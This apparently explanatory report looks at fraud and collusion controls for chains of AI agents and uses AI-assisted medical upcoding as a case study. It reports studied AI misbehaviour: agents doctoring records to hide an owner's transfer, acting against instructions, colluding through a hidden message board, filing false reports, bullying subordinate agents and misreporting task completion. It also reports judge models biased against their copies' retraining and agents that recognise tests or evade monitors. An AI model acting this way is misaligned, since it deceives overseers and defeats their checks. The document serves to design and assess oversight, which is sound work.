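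None of these experiments tests that arrangement. A company could test it by planting false bills and running the same chain four ways, with and without a private channel between the two agents, and with and without a target for clearing bills. If false payments rose only when the agents had both the channel and the target, that would be good evidence of a compromised checker. If they rose with the target alone, the rise would not require collusion.

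Coalition advantage would be the wrong measure for this test because it measures losses among the other agents. When a company pays $10,000 for the 80-unit delivery, the company loses $2,000 but no agent is worse off, so the loss would appear only in the overall regret.

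## Has AI already inflated real bills?

American hospitals and clinics already use software to write medical bills. Insurers say their costs have risen because this software encourages upcoding, or billing under codes that pay too much. Hospitals say the software records real illnesses that doctors used to leave out.

### From the visit to the payment

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinician's note. Coding software then searches the note, the laboratory results and the rest of the patient's record for diagnoses to bill. According to BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee's *Why AI in medical billing matters for health care costs*, the software may send its suggestions to the clinician or to a coder, who turns notes into billing codes. Some products assign the codes automatically.

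| Step | What software may do | Where a person signs or approves | Who gains from a higher code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note | Draft it from the conversation | The clinician signs | The clinician, if pay depends on the work billed |
| Codes | Suggest or assign them | A clinician or coder, unless the step is automatic | The hospital or clinic |
| Claim | Fill it in and send it | The billing office, in some cases | The hospital or clinic |
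| Insurer's check | Pay, lower the code or refuse | A reviewer, sometimes only after an appeal | Nobody at the insurer, which saves money by lowering the code |

Hospitals mostly receive a fixed payment for each stay, based on the patient's diagnosis group. A secondary diagnosis, such as anemia after childbirth, can move the stay into a higher-paying tier. According to RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, only about a quarter of the more than 73,000 diagnosis codes can have this effect. Office visits have levels from 1 to 5, and higher levels pay more.

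Software vendors also benefit if their products raise revenue. *Policy brief: ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race* notes that the scribe company Ambience said in a 2025 funding announcement that its platform "drives revenue-cycle performance", whereas it might once have stressed the time it saved doctors.

Shryock (2026) points out in *Your AI scribe is saving you time* that the physician signs every AI-written note. That signature is a better safeguard than the matching agent in the purchasing chain, because the physician was present at the visit. But the physician still has to notice the errors. In a trial described by Xi (2026) in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, both scribes tested produced clinically significant inaccuracies. If the coding software sends its suggestion to a coder, the person who approves the code never saw the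 patient.

Insurers use software too. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) describes algorithms that automatically lower codes that look too high, and others that compare each provider's codes with those of its peers.

### Anemia after childbirth

Blue Health Intelligence, the data company of the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, looked for signs of upcoding in hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) first measured how often hospitals coded a stay as complex. The share of stays coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% at the 10% of hospitals with the largest increase, and from 51.2% to 55.4% at the others.

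The researchers then examined one diagnosis, anemia after heavy bleeding, in mothers who had just given birth. Doctors often treat severe cases with a blood transfusion, which also appears in the claims. They compared hospitals where use of the anemia code had grown by more than 30% with all other hospitals.

| Share of maternity admissions | April to June 2022 | January to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
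| Fast-growing hospitals: anemia code | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Fast-growing hospitals: transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anemia code | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The fast-growing hospitals had about one extra transfusion for every 21 extra diagnoses. But these hospitals started well below the others, so some may have been missing real cases. About half of their increase brought them level with the other hospitals, and the rest took them above.

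The lack of a transfusion is also weak evidence against any one diagnosis, because even at the other hospitals, at least 87% of the women with the anemia code had no transfusion in early 2025.

An audit by one Blue Cross plan provides stronger evidence. The plan reviewed maternity cases at a hospital system with one of the country's largest increases in complex coding. From 2022 to 2024, the share of the system's maternity admissions with the anemia code rose from 2.9% to 23.5%. Fewer than 20% of the reviewed cases met established clinical criteria. If those cases were typical of 2024, at least 18.8% of the system's maternity admissions that year should not have had an anemia code.

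The auditors worked for an insurer that would save money by rejecting the codes, and the study doesn't report the number of cases or the criteria. It also doesn't establish that this hospital system used AI. Wennberg and colleagues sorted hospitals by how fast their coding had grown, and linked the growth to AI mainly because it happened while hospitals were adopting it.

### How the insurers reached $2.3 billion

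To estimate the cost of more complex coding, Wennberg and colleagues compared what insurers paid in 2024–2025 with what they would have paid if the share of complex stays had remained at its 2022–2023 level. In simplified form,

extra spending = number of stays × rise in the complex share × extra payment for a complex stay

Suppose insurers pay for 1,000 hospital stays, at $10,000 for a simple stay and $15,000 for a complex one. If the complex share rises from 50% to 54%, the extra spending is 1,000 × 0.04 × $5,000 = $200,000. The method removes the effect of rising prices, but it counts all $200,000 as due to coding, even if 40 more patients really were sicker.

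The study itself gives no national total, but Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* puts the extra spending at about $663 million for inpatient care and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. The inpatient figure presumably comes from the method above. Becker's *BCBS study* reports that the researchers projected both figures nationally, but neither the study nor the association's announcements explain the projection or the outpatient estimate.

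The link to AI is even weaker. The association first looked at hospitals that had announced their use of AI, or whose vendors had. At one of them, the complexity of cases rose by 6.7% after the announcement, compared with 0.9% at other hospitals in the state. It then looked at all hospitals and found the same pattern at some, so the total may include hospitals that used no AI for coding. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research*, the press release that announced the figures, states only that the spending "may be tied" to AI-enabled coding.

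In September 2026, the association published a new estimate of $942 million in extra costs to its member plans from 2023 to 2025. This period overlaps with the one covered by the earlier estimate, so the two figures should not be added together. According to Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026), about 70% of the $942 million came from secondary diagnoses, which the association said software can often derive from a single laboratory value. In *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, Muoio (2026) reports that Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, conceded that there "may be an element of correct coding" but thought upcoding was more likely.

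### Six health systems with AI scribes

*Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, by the health data company Trilliant Health, examines six large health systems that had announced their use of ambient AI scribes. It calculates the share of outpatient visits that each system billed at the two highest levels.

| Health system | Returning patients, 2018 | 2024 | New patients, 2018 | 2024 |
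|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59.8% | 67.2% | 51.3% | 64.8% |
| B | 40.9% | 52.7% | 42.9% | 57.6% |
| C | 65.3% | 72.9% | 60.5% | 80.0% |
| D | 50.4% | 60.2% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| E | 56.6% | 64.6% | 47.5% | 67.0% |
| F | 47.8% | 57.7% | 43.7% | 60.2% |

The share rose everywhere, by 7 to 12 percentage points for returning patients and 13 to 20 for new ones. But the study has no comparison group of health systems without scribes, and much of the period came before scribes were common. In 2021, new rules also changed how clinicians choose a visit's level, basing it on the difficulty of the medical decision or the total time spent.

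Trilliant's earlier research offers a rough baseline. In physicians' offices across the country, the share of returning patients' visits billed at level 4 rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023, or 6.5 points. The smallest rise among the six systems was only slightly larger, even though it covered two levels and one more year. Visit levels had been rising since long before 2018, as Asser (2023) describes in *Outpatient Visit Bills are Increasing in Intensity Levels*, which covers claims from 2004 to 2021.

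Bills can become inflated without a conspiracy. If several health systems buy similar software that tends to choose the higher of two plausible codes, their bills will rise together. Trilliant may be right that fraud is unlikely because it would require "some amount of conspiratorial activity" between software companies or among doctors at unrelated health systems. But it also accepts that system-wide software decisions could overstate how complex visits are, and that even an extra $10 to $40 a visit could add up to millions of dollars.

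### The hospitals' reply

The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the insurers' claims unsubstantiated. It argues that patients are older and sicker, that simpler care has moved out of hospitals, that coding rules have changed, and that people still validate the codes.

The association cites a rise of about 5% in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024 as evidence that patients are sicker. But hospitals calculate that index from the same diagnosis groups they use for billing, so upcoding would raise it too. An ageing population and the move to outpatient care also don't explain the anemia figures well. Most American births still take place in hospitals, and these two trends are unlikely to triple one diagnosis at some hospitals in three years while leaving it almost flat at the rest.

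The objection to using transfusions is stronger. In HFMA's *Payer study* (2026), Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association, which represents hospital finance staff, notes that doctors often treat anemia after childbirth with iron, medication or observation. A clinical documentation specialist writing in RACmonitor adds that national coding rules allow hospitals to report a secondary diagnosis if it required evaluation, tests, extra nursing or a longer stay, but concedes that some hospitals may report this type of anemia too often. The objection does not apply to the audit, which tested the cases against clinical criteria instead of looking for transfusions.

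The hospital association also points out that insurers have an interest in the finding, since they can use it to justify paying less. It accuses them of lowering codes automatically without reading the medical records, and cites an estimate that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans. These private insurance plans receive more public money for sicker members, but pay hospitals less when hospital bills show milder illness. Hospitals have an equally strong interest in denying that they upcode.

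In private, insurers and providers reportedly agree that scribes are leading to higher billing codes. Trang (2026), in STAT News, quotes Caroline Pearson, who runs the Peterson institute, as saying that investors, insurers and providers at a meeting accepted "One hundred percent" that scribes were "increasing coding intensity". Higher codes need not be false, but the institute notes that even accurate coding would push up costs, because insurers would pay more for the same care.

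### Telling better recording from inflation

To separate the two, independent reviewers would need to examine patients' records without seeing the codes. The records would have to come from both before and after the software arrived and include patients who did not receive the code.

At one of the fast-growing hospitals, the number of anemia codes per 1,000 births rose from 40 to 123. Suppose reviewers found that 90 women per 1,000 births met the clinical criteria in each period, and that the hospital had correctly coded 40 of them in the first period and 85 in the second. Better recording would then account for 45 of the 83 additional codes, and the other 38 would be false. The Blue Cross plan could not make this calculation from its audit because it checked only patients with the code, which can reveal false diagnoses but not missed ones.

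Blood tests would be particularly useful because they don't depend on what the scribe wrote. For office visits, a recording could let a reviewer check the note against independent evidence, much like a count at the loading dock.

A second comparison, between clinicians with and without the software, would show whether AI caused the change. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, made this comparison at the University of California, San Francisco. They studied about 1.2 million visits to 1,565 physicians, 698 of whom adopted a scribe. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among physicians without a scribe from the change among those with one:

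effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

The outcome measured was relative value units, the points Medicare uses to price a service. Adopters billed 0.04 more units per visit and 1.81 more per week, and the weekly gain is worth about $3,044 a year at Medicare rates. An editorial quoted in Becker's *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* puts the weekly gain at 5.8% and the increase in visits at 2.8%. Roughly half of the gain therefore came from more visits and half from billing more per visit.

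This is better evidence that scribes raise bills, although the physicians chose whether to adopt one and all worked for the same health system. The effect is also much smaller than some vendors' customers report. The Peterson institute cites a health system that gained $1,004 per provider per month, or about $12,000 a year, in a report on the scribe company Suki's product. Part of the gap may be because private insurers pay more than Medicare. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, another hospital group found a gain of only $167 per month and attributed it to seeing more patients.

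Holmgren and colleagues found no increase in the share of claims that insurers denied. The editorial concluded that scribes can raise revenue "without compromising billing integrity", but denials are a poor test of that because an insurer that checks a code against the note will pay if the two agree, even if the note is wrong. The three-way match passes a copied receiving figure for the same reason. Holmgren and colleagues more cautiously say that further research must establish whether the extra units reflect more care, accurate coding or upcoding.

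Studies of the notes don't settle the question either. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarises a study in which scribes produced longer notes, which fits the hospitals' argument. But in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, notes written with a scribe were 690 characters shorter after adjustment for differences between visits. A note's length doesn't establish whether it is accurate or includes every billable detail, so the note still has to be checked against the visit.

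### How well the case fits

In medical billing, as in a chain of AI agents, each step relies on the one before it. The scribe's note is the evidence for the code, and the code is the basis for the insurer's decision. An error in the note can therefore pass later checks that rely on it, without anyone agreeing to cheat. If the audited anemia codes were wrong and nobody intended it, they would be a large-scale example of an outcome that resembles collusion.

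Insurers can compare providers with their peers instead of relying on the note, much as a bid-rigging screen compares bids. But if most providers adopt software that raises billing codes, the average will rise too, and inflated bills will look normal. Providers without the software may then look unusually cheap, but they could still lose money if insurers cut payments for everyone, a risk the Peterson institute raises.

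It is a less exact match because people are involved. Clinicians sign the notes, managers choose the software, and hospitals keep the extra revenue. Allison Oakes, Trilliant's chief research officer, says in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement* that the effect depends on how the tools are "tuned". If a manager chose settings knowing they would produce false codes, the software would be a tool for ordinary fraud. Even if no manager knew, a hospital could be liable for false claims it should have noticed.

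Many hospitals in the data also had nothing like a full chain of agents. Wennberg and colleagues cite a survey of 43 non-profit health systems in autumn 2024, in which 60% were testing or using ambient scribes and 45% were testing or using automatic coding. Some of the anemia codes may have come from human coders working under new instructions.

Claims data could at least show whether the new codes are mostly ones that raise payments. If software simply records patients' conditions more fully, diagnoses that don't raise payments should increase about as much as those that do. If the increase is concentrated in the quarter of codes that can raise a payment, somebody has probably directed the search towards revenue. Some of those diagnoses could still be real, so reviewers would need to check the patients' records first.

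## Which controls carry over to agent chains?

Checking billing codes against blood tests can work on software as well as on people, because the test result doesn't depend on who or what chose the code. Other controls rely on things that only people have, such as a job to lose or a colleague who gets suspicious.

Idowu and colleagues sort the human measures against collusion into five groups and propose a version of each for AI agents. They also list objections to their own proposals.

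| Group | Human example | Proposed version for agents | Main objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, bans from bidding | Penalties in training, fewer permissions, removal | It is hard to tell which agent caused the outcome, and a developer can relaunch a banned agent with small changes |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first to confess | Immunity or a bounty for the first agent to report | Agents may file false reports, or may have no awareness of anything to confess |
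| Monitoring and auditing | Statistical screens | Logs of messages and actions, overseer agents, random audits | Similar agents can look coordinated, and agents may learn to evade detection |
| Market design | Sealed bids | Restricted messages, different information for each agent, a mix of models | The same limits can block useful cooperation |
| Governance | Staff rotation, outside observers | Rotating models, independent oversight, gradual rollout, a human off-switch | Agents handle too many transactions for people to follow |

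The paper that proposes this mapping bases it on earlier studies and does not test it. Many of those studies concern rival sellers, who profit from colluding, unlike most agents in a purchasing chain. Measures that change motives should therefore carry over less well than measures that bring in new evidence about what was delivered.

Whether a control carries over also depends on who can apply it. In its study for the Australian government, Gradient Institute distinguishes three situations. A company can inspect, log and stop all of its own agents. If its purchasing agent deals with a supplier's agent, the two companies need shared rules and monitoring data. On the open internet, nobody governs all the agents, and a company may not know who controls the agent it is dealing with. Most of the controls below are for a chain inside one company.

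### Separating duties

Segregation of duties works on people because each person knows different things and a dishonest one has to persuade the others to take part. Giving seven agents different job titles provides neither safeguard if they share a model and read the same records, so the separation has to come from what each agent can read and write.

Blind receiving, for example, has a simple agent version. The receiving agent never sees the quantity ordered, so it can't copy it. It might still invent a number, but that number would rarely equal the 100 ordered, so the three-way match would usually fail and someone would investigate.

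Gradient Institute recommends structured handoffs, in which agents pass information in fixed fields instead of free text. A purchasing company could add a field for the source of each quantity and let a bill through only if the source is a count or a weight. The institute also suggests saving checkpoints so that a company can return the system to an earlier state. Returning to a checkpoint would restore the records in a purchasing chain, but not money already paid.

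In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a design that divides work among a planner that proposes actions, a gate that approves or refuses them, an executor that carries them out and an auditor that reviews the records. The design blocked most harmful actions, and a large part of the benefit came from hard limits on what the executor could do. But it also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. At that rate, a company with 10,000 honest bills a month would have to handle 1,110 by hand. Jing tested ordinary computer operations, not bills, so the rate for a payment system could be very different.

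Separation fails if agents can approve their own requests by passing them through each other. Jing takes this point from an industry analysis. Separation also fails if the limits exist only in the agents' instructions. Jing found that telling models to seek approval before dangerous actions did not reliably stop them.

### Tips from other agents

Tips exposed more human frauds than any other method because people notice things that the records don't show, and some have a reason to speak up. An agent can detect only what reaches it as data, but it can read every message it receives, and a company can tell it to report problems.

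Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, tested whether agents report a cheating teammate. They put agents in teams of three with a scripted fourth member and gave each agent a programming task whose tests it could not pass honestly. In 140 teams, the fourth member said that it had written the expected answer into its code and that everyone did this. The instructions did not ask anyone to report others.

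About 30% of the 420 agents in these teams mentioned the teammate's cheating in their final report to the user. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so 87% to 97% of the time, and the other five models 0% to 20%. These percentages imply that the two Claude models wrote about 108 of the 126 reports that mentioned it. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents submitted their work as soon as the tests passed, so they never opened the teammate's message and weren't staying silent to protect anyone.

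In the experiment, the models that reported cheating were the two Claude models, which did not cheat themselves. The other five often did. If every agent in a chain runs on the same model, tips might therefore be common only where cheating is rare. Tips would be most useful in a mixed chain, where a model that reports can see the work of one that cheats.

The experiment also made reporting easy because the teammate confessed. In the 80-unit delivery, the receiving agent records 100 units without comment, so the matching agent has nothing to report.

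Training can make reporting less common. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to work in organisations of up to nine agents that all received the same reward for the group's result. They tested versions from different stages of training in three scenarios, with 30 runs of each.

| Scenario | What counted as a report | After 50 training steps | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
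| A chance to take control from a human committee | A concern filed with an inspector | 100% of runs | 7% of runs or fewer |
| A doctored safety report to sign | An engineer telling the regulator | 68% of engineers | 53% of engineers |
| Pressure to join a cyberattack | A message to the evaluations team | 77% of runs | 0% of runs |

The overall fall in reporting in the safety scenario could be due to chance, and reporting dropped to 36% partway through before recovering. In the other two scenarios, it never recovered.

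The agents nearly always refused to take part in the wrongdoing, even when they no longer reported it. A company that tests only whether an agent refuses to approve a false bill would miss the decline in reporting. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they did not test this. If they are right, rewarding a whole purchasing chain for the number of bills it clears could also reduce reporting.

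In a real incident that fits this pattern, a group of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack the company Hugging Face in 2026. Anderson notes that there is no evidence any of them tried to report or stop the others. One possible reason is that the agents that found the group's message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

### Reports that are wrong or go to the wrong place

Sometimes the wrongdoer is the person giving the agent its instructions. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) simulated a founder closing down his startup. The company's files showed a $35,000 transfer to his personal account, and he wanted the agent to help pay out investors and tidy the records.

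In 119 of 260 runs, the agent altered a company record in a way that could hide evidence against him. The rate ranged from all 20 runs for DeepSeek V4 to none for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produced failures, so these figures are not a general ranking of models. They suggest, however, that some agents would be as useful to a dishonest manager as Wortham's subordinates at Amazon were.

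Other runs failed in the opposite way. One GPT-5.5 agent passed details from the founder's files to a lawyer, then warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop. The agent was right about the money, but an agent that misread the files could do serious damage by acting the same way.

Models sometimes mistake harmless conduct for wrongdoing. Anthropic's *Petri* describes an auditing tool that the company used to test 14 models with 111 sets of starting instructions. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*, some models tried to report conduct that the scenario explicitly called harmless, such as discharging clean water into the ocean. The researchers thought the models were responding to cues in the story. A purchasing agent could likewise report an urgent order from a new supplier just because it resembles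 a fraud.

Where a report goes also matters. SnitchBench, a test whose instructions Willison reproduces, counts only attempts to contact government agencies or the media. It ignores emails to a company's compliance office, which an employer would find most useful. *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues for agents that send evidence through the company's internal whistleblowing channel without notifying the user. This kind of report comes closest to an employee's tip, and it would still work if the user were committing the fraud.

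The law does not yet clearly cover either kind of report. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) notes that the EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report wrongdoing, but that it is unclear whether it covers someone who delegates the reporting to an agent. Liability for a wrongful report is also unsettled.

Agents may even file false reports for their own advantage. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, ran simulations in which competing agents could report each other for breaking rules, and the system immediately removed any reported agent. Half of the agents were bad actors. Some of these ran on a model that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations.

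In the simulated social media and chatbot markets, these agents filed false reports against competitors, and the system removed honest agents nearly as fast as dishonest ones. In a fishing simulation, where greedy rivals depleted the shared stock, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate. Their honesty apparently depended on whether it helped them.

The most effective remedy was to keep a reliability score for each agent and lower it more steeply after repeated false reports. The best version removed half as many good agents as the original rule while removing the same share of bad ones. Agents within one company's purchasing chain have less reason to eliminate each other, but rival suppliers' agents might try to. A company should therefore respond to a tip by checking the goods rather than automatically blocking the supplier.

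### Suppliers, customers and the people who ordered the goods

People outside the chain have an advantage over every agent in it because they may have seen the goods or the patient. In the 80-unit delivery, the technician who opens the boxes is best placed to notice that 20 parts are missing. The technician works for the company but not in its purchasing process.

Suppliers are less reliable informants, because they will complain about being underpaid but may not notice an overpayment, or may prefer not to mention it. Losing bidders and a supplier's former employees have better reasons to report an overcharge.

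A company could ask for this information instead of waiting for it. After some payments, chosen at random, it could ask the department that ordered the goods how many usable parts arrived, without saying how many it paid for. In medical billing, an insurer could show patients their recorded diagnoses and ask whether a doctor had discussed them.

The weak point of this control is whoever reads the replies. An agent that handles complaints may look up the technician's order, find three matching figures and close the case, so the replies should go to a person outside the purchasing process. The evidence for this control comes from human fraud, but the control should carry over well because it depends so little on who made the false entry.

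### Management review

A good manager knows things an invoice doesn't show, for instance that the maintenance department has never used 100 of these parts in a month. The reviewer in an agent chain could be a person, another copy of the same model, or a different model.

A human reviewer can phone the stockroom to check a bill, but has limited time. Reviewing 10,000 bills a month for two minutes each would take 333 hours, roughly the work of two full-time employees. Two minutes is enough to see that three numbers match, but not to find out where they came from. In 250 hours, the same employees could review 500 bills for half an hour each, and would learn more about how the chain goes wrong.

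A second copy of the same model costs far less but tends to miss the same bills, and it may also be a biased judge. Lynch and colleagues gave models 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied. The correct answer was always no. The judges also learned that developers would use "non-compliant" labels to train such refusals out of future models. Five Claude judges gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of calls, compared with 1% to 14% for four judges from other developers.

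When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, the error rate of Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74% to 3%. This shows that a judge's verdict can depend on its stated consequences, but not that models protect their own copies in general, because the transcripts concerned values that Claude models tend to defend. A company probably shouldn't tell an approval agent that a rejected bill counts against another agent, or that the company is short of time.

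Clear criteria also helped. With a stricter definition of compliance, Claude Mythos Preview's error rate fell from 86% to 7%, although it gave no valid label in most of the remaining calls. For a payment check, this is still an improvement, because a bill without a valid label can go to a person.

Anderson recommends that monitors always be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from different families. This is sensible, but changing family usually helps only a little, so measuring how often the two models miss the same problems is a better guide to choosing a monitor.

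Putting an agent in charge of other agents adds another risk, because the manager could hide problems from the people above it. *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* tested how models manage a subordinate agent that refuses to do its task. Models from every developer except Anthropic threatened the subordinate, and the Grok and Gemini models also falsely reported that the task was complete.

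What any of these reviewers can look up beyond the matched documents matters more than who or what the reviewer is.

### Surprise audits

An agent doesn't prepare for a scheduled count as a bribed clerk does, but it may behave differently if it recognises a test. In one of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation.

Replaying real transactions reduces that problem. The company picks past bills at random and runs them through a copy of the chain that can't pay anyone, starting from the original documents instead of the agents' summaries. It can also rerun a bill, changing one fact at a time, which would be impractical with a clerk who remembers the first attempt.

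| Version of the bill | Quantity ordered | Delivery notice | Honest entry | Entry by an agent that copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | No count | "Not counted" | 100 |
| Order changed | 120 | No count | "Not counted" | 120 |
| Count added | 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 or 100 |

If the received quantity changes whenever the order changes, the agent is copying. For suspected collusion, Idowu and colleagues similarly propose replaying the events without communication between the agents to see whether the pattern persists.

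The number of replays depends on how rare the problem is. If the chain handles a share *f* of bills wrongly, then

chance that *n* random replays include at least one = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a problem affects 2% of bills, 150 replays give a 95% chance of including an affected bill. If it affects 0.5%, the same chance takes about 600 replays. Replay can show how the agent fills a gap, but not how many parts arrived months ago. It would also mislead if the developer has since updated the model, because the company would be testing a different agent.

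Audits deter people as well as catching them, but the deterrent effect carries over poorly to AI agents. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested agents that made market decisions. Telling them that their behaviour, their reasoning or both would be monitored generally reduced collusion only marginally. In one condition, agents that expected their reasoning to be monitored colluded significantly more.

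Ozer and colleagues also told half of their teams that a human auditor read the team's chat. This had no reliable effect on whether agents reported the cheating teammate (31% against 29%), but it roughly doubled the share that broke a rule against discussing their own tasks, from 3.2% to 6.3%. Most of the messages that broke the rule pointed out the faulty test, so some agents may have seen the auditor as someone to inform. A company should run audits rather than rely on telling agents about them.

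### Reconciliation with an outside source

A bank reconciliation is useful because the bank keeps its own record, which the company's employees can't edit. The equivalent for an agent chain is to check each important fact against a source that no agent in the chain can write to.

In several cases in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents reported that they had completed a task, but the state of the underlying system contradicted their reports. Checking the system would have revealed the problem more dependably than asking the agent again.

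The outside source has to bear on the fact in question. For the 80-unit delivery, that rules out the bank statement, but the carrier's scale could help. Suppose that each part weighs 2 kg, the pallet and packaging weigh 20 kg, and the scale shows 180 kg. Then

(180 − 20) ÷ 2 = 80 parts

The reading should go directly from the carrier to the matching software. If the receiving agent retypes it, it is no longer an independent source. The supplier's shipping notice would be a poor substitute, because it may repeat the quantity on the invoice.

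The comparison also has to cover individual items, because invented transactions can make totals agree, as they did in the Penrose Labs tests. A supplier could defeat the weight check by adding scrap to the pallet, but it would have to commit fraud deliberately rather than just benefit from an agent's guess.

This control should carry over better than any other in this section because it doesn't depend on why the record is wrong. It works equally well whether the record comes from a bribed clerk, a careless clerk or an agent that copies.

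### Rotation

Job rotation works because the replacement has no deal with the supplier, but a restarted agent runs on the same model with the same instructions. If the form still requires a quantity that nobody counted, the agent will probably fill in that field the same way it did before.

A restart clears a shortcut from the agent's working memory, but the shortcut may survive elsewhere. According to Anderson, OpenAI cleared its agents' message board before it had detected that the board existed, and the agents eventually re-established it. In a purchasing system, an agent could likewise relearn the shortcut in every new session from old receipts marked "paid".

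Changing the model is closer to replacing the clerk. If the old and new models each miss 5% of false bills, alternating between them won't reduce the average number missed, but it may expose a difference between them. If the old model holds 1% of a supplier's bills and the new one holds 6%, either the new model is too strict or the old one was missing something, and a person can find out which by examining the held bills.

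Idowu and colleagues also suggest rotating the agents' partners and the settings of the agents that oversee them. They cite a study by Keppo and colleagues in which a greater variety of algorithms reduced collusion, but those agents were rivals setting prices. The case for rotation in billing rests more on reasoning than on direct tests. Rotation would fail against a weakness that the old and new models share. Each new model may also bring its own errors, so the company would need to test it with planted bills first.

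### Data monitoring

Companies can record far more about agents than about clerks, whose thinking they can't log. Idowu and colleagues recommend logging the messages between agents, every action they take and everything they read from or write to memory. If the log shows that an agent copied the quantity on a receipt from the purchase order, a simple search can find every other receipt that an agent filled in the same way.

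The log is useful only if it is complete and if software writes it, rather than the agent reporting on its own work. Jing found that when several processes wrote to the same log at once, the system silently lost about 10% of records with two processes and 31% with eight. A company can catch this by comparing the number of log entries with the number of payments.

Someone also has to read the logs. *How good are slop-vestigators?* gave AI models the records of an incident involving a swarm of agents, and the best models covered up to 51% of the known findings. AI investigators can therefore narrow a search, but an incident can't be closed just because they found nothing more.

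Agents' conversations may reveal little about whether they are colluding. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated committees in which some agents had secret instructions to push for a particular decision. In 57% of attempts, none of the colluding agents argued for that decision publicly before the vote. Monitors that read the models' internal activity seemed to do much better, but they mostly detected that an agent had received the instructions, not that it had decided to follow them.

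The opposite mistake is to infer a conspiracy from similar behavior. If 20 receiving agents at a company's 20 warehouses all started entering the quantity ordered instead of the quantity received in the same week, a software update or a change to the form would be a more likely cause than a plan, provided the agents run on the same model. The same pattern among clerks would suggest a plan. Idowu and colleagues identify this as the basic difficulty of monitoring, since similar training can make agents act alike without any contact.

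The company can look for the cause by running one of the agents alone. If that agent still copies the order, the cause is something the agents share. If it stops copying, the agents' messages are worth reading. The company has overpaid either way, so it should hold the affected bills before it determines the cause.

Monitoring that compares agents with each other can miss a fault they all share, just as comparing hospitals with each other can miss a change in billing codes that happens at most of them at once. Comparing receipts with stock counts avoids this problem because the stock counts don't come from the agents.

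### Behavioural warning signs

In ACFE's 2026 study, 84% of fraudsters showed at least one of the behavioural warning signs on its list. The two most common were living beyond their means (39%) and having financial difficulties (29%), while 9% had a divorce or family problems. None of these has an equivalent in an AI agent.

Because the survey covers only fraudsters, the 84% doesn't measure how well the signs pick out a thief, even among people.

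A few signs concern work and suggest things a company could measure. An unusually close association with a vendor or customer (17%) might correspond to an agent that holds one supplier's bills less often than similar bills from others. Unwillingness to share duties (12%) might correspond to an agent that keeps performing steps assigned to another. These are analogies, and nobody has established that such patterns predict false bills.

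A model's internal activity might provide warnings that have no human equivalent. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026), one agent pressed another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, such as a password-like token. A probe read the second agent's internal activity just before each reply. At a threshold set to flag 5% of harmless replies, the probe caught 82% of the replies that gave the secret away. An AI monitor that hadn't been trained on examples caught 26%, with a similar false alarm rate.

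A classifier that used only the words in the same exchanges performed nearly as well as the probe, so most of the probe's advantage came from training on labelled examples rather than from looking inside the model. The probe also flagged disclosures that the rules allowed. If 100 of 10,000 replies revealed a secret, the probe would raise 82 correct warnings and 495 false ones.

Such a probe might help where one agent pressures another to approve a bill. It is less likely to help with the 80-unit delivery, where the agent faces no pressure and may process the copied quantity like any other figure.

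### Sanctions and leniency

In ACFE's cases, employers dismissed 68% of the fraudsters and referred 54% of cases to law enforcement. Dismissal removes the fraudster and may deter others. An agent has no income, reputation or freedom to lose, so a company has to consider removal and deterrence separately.

Removing an offender still works when the offender is an agent. A company can suspend the agent or revoke its permission to enter receipts without deciding whether it meant harm. But if the replacement runs on the same model and fills in the same form, the company has effectively restarted the same agent.

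A penalty deters an agent only if it affects what the agent does next. For a model that is still learning, the penalty can be part of the training. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues in which simple learning programs set prices, and collusion fell towards zero as the penalty rose. Once training is over, a fine doesn't change a model's behaviour unless the developer retrains it or someone puts the penalty in its instructions. Putting the penalty in the instructions had some success in the governed Cournot market.

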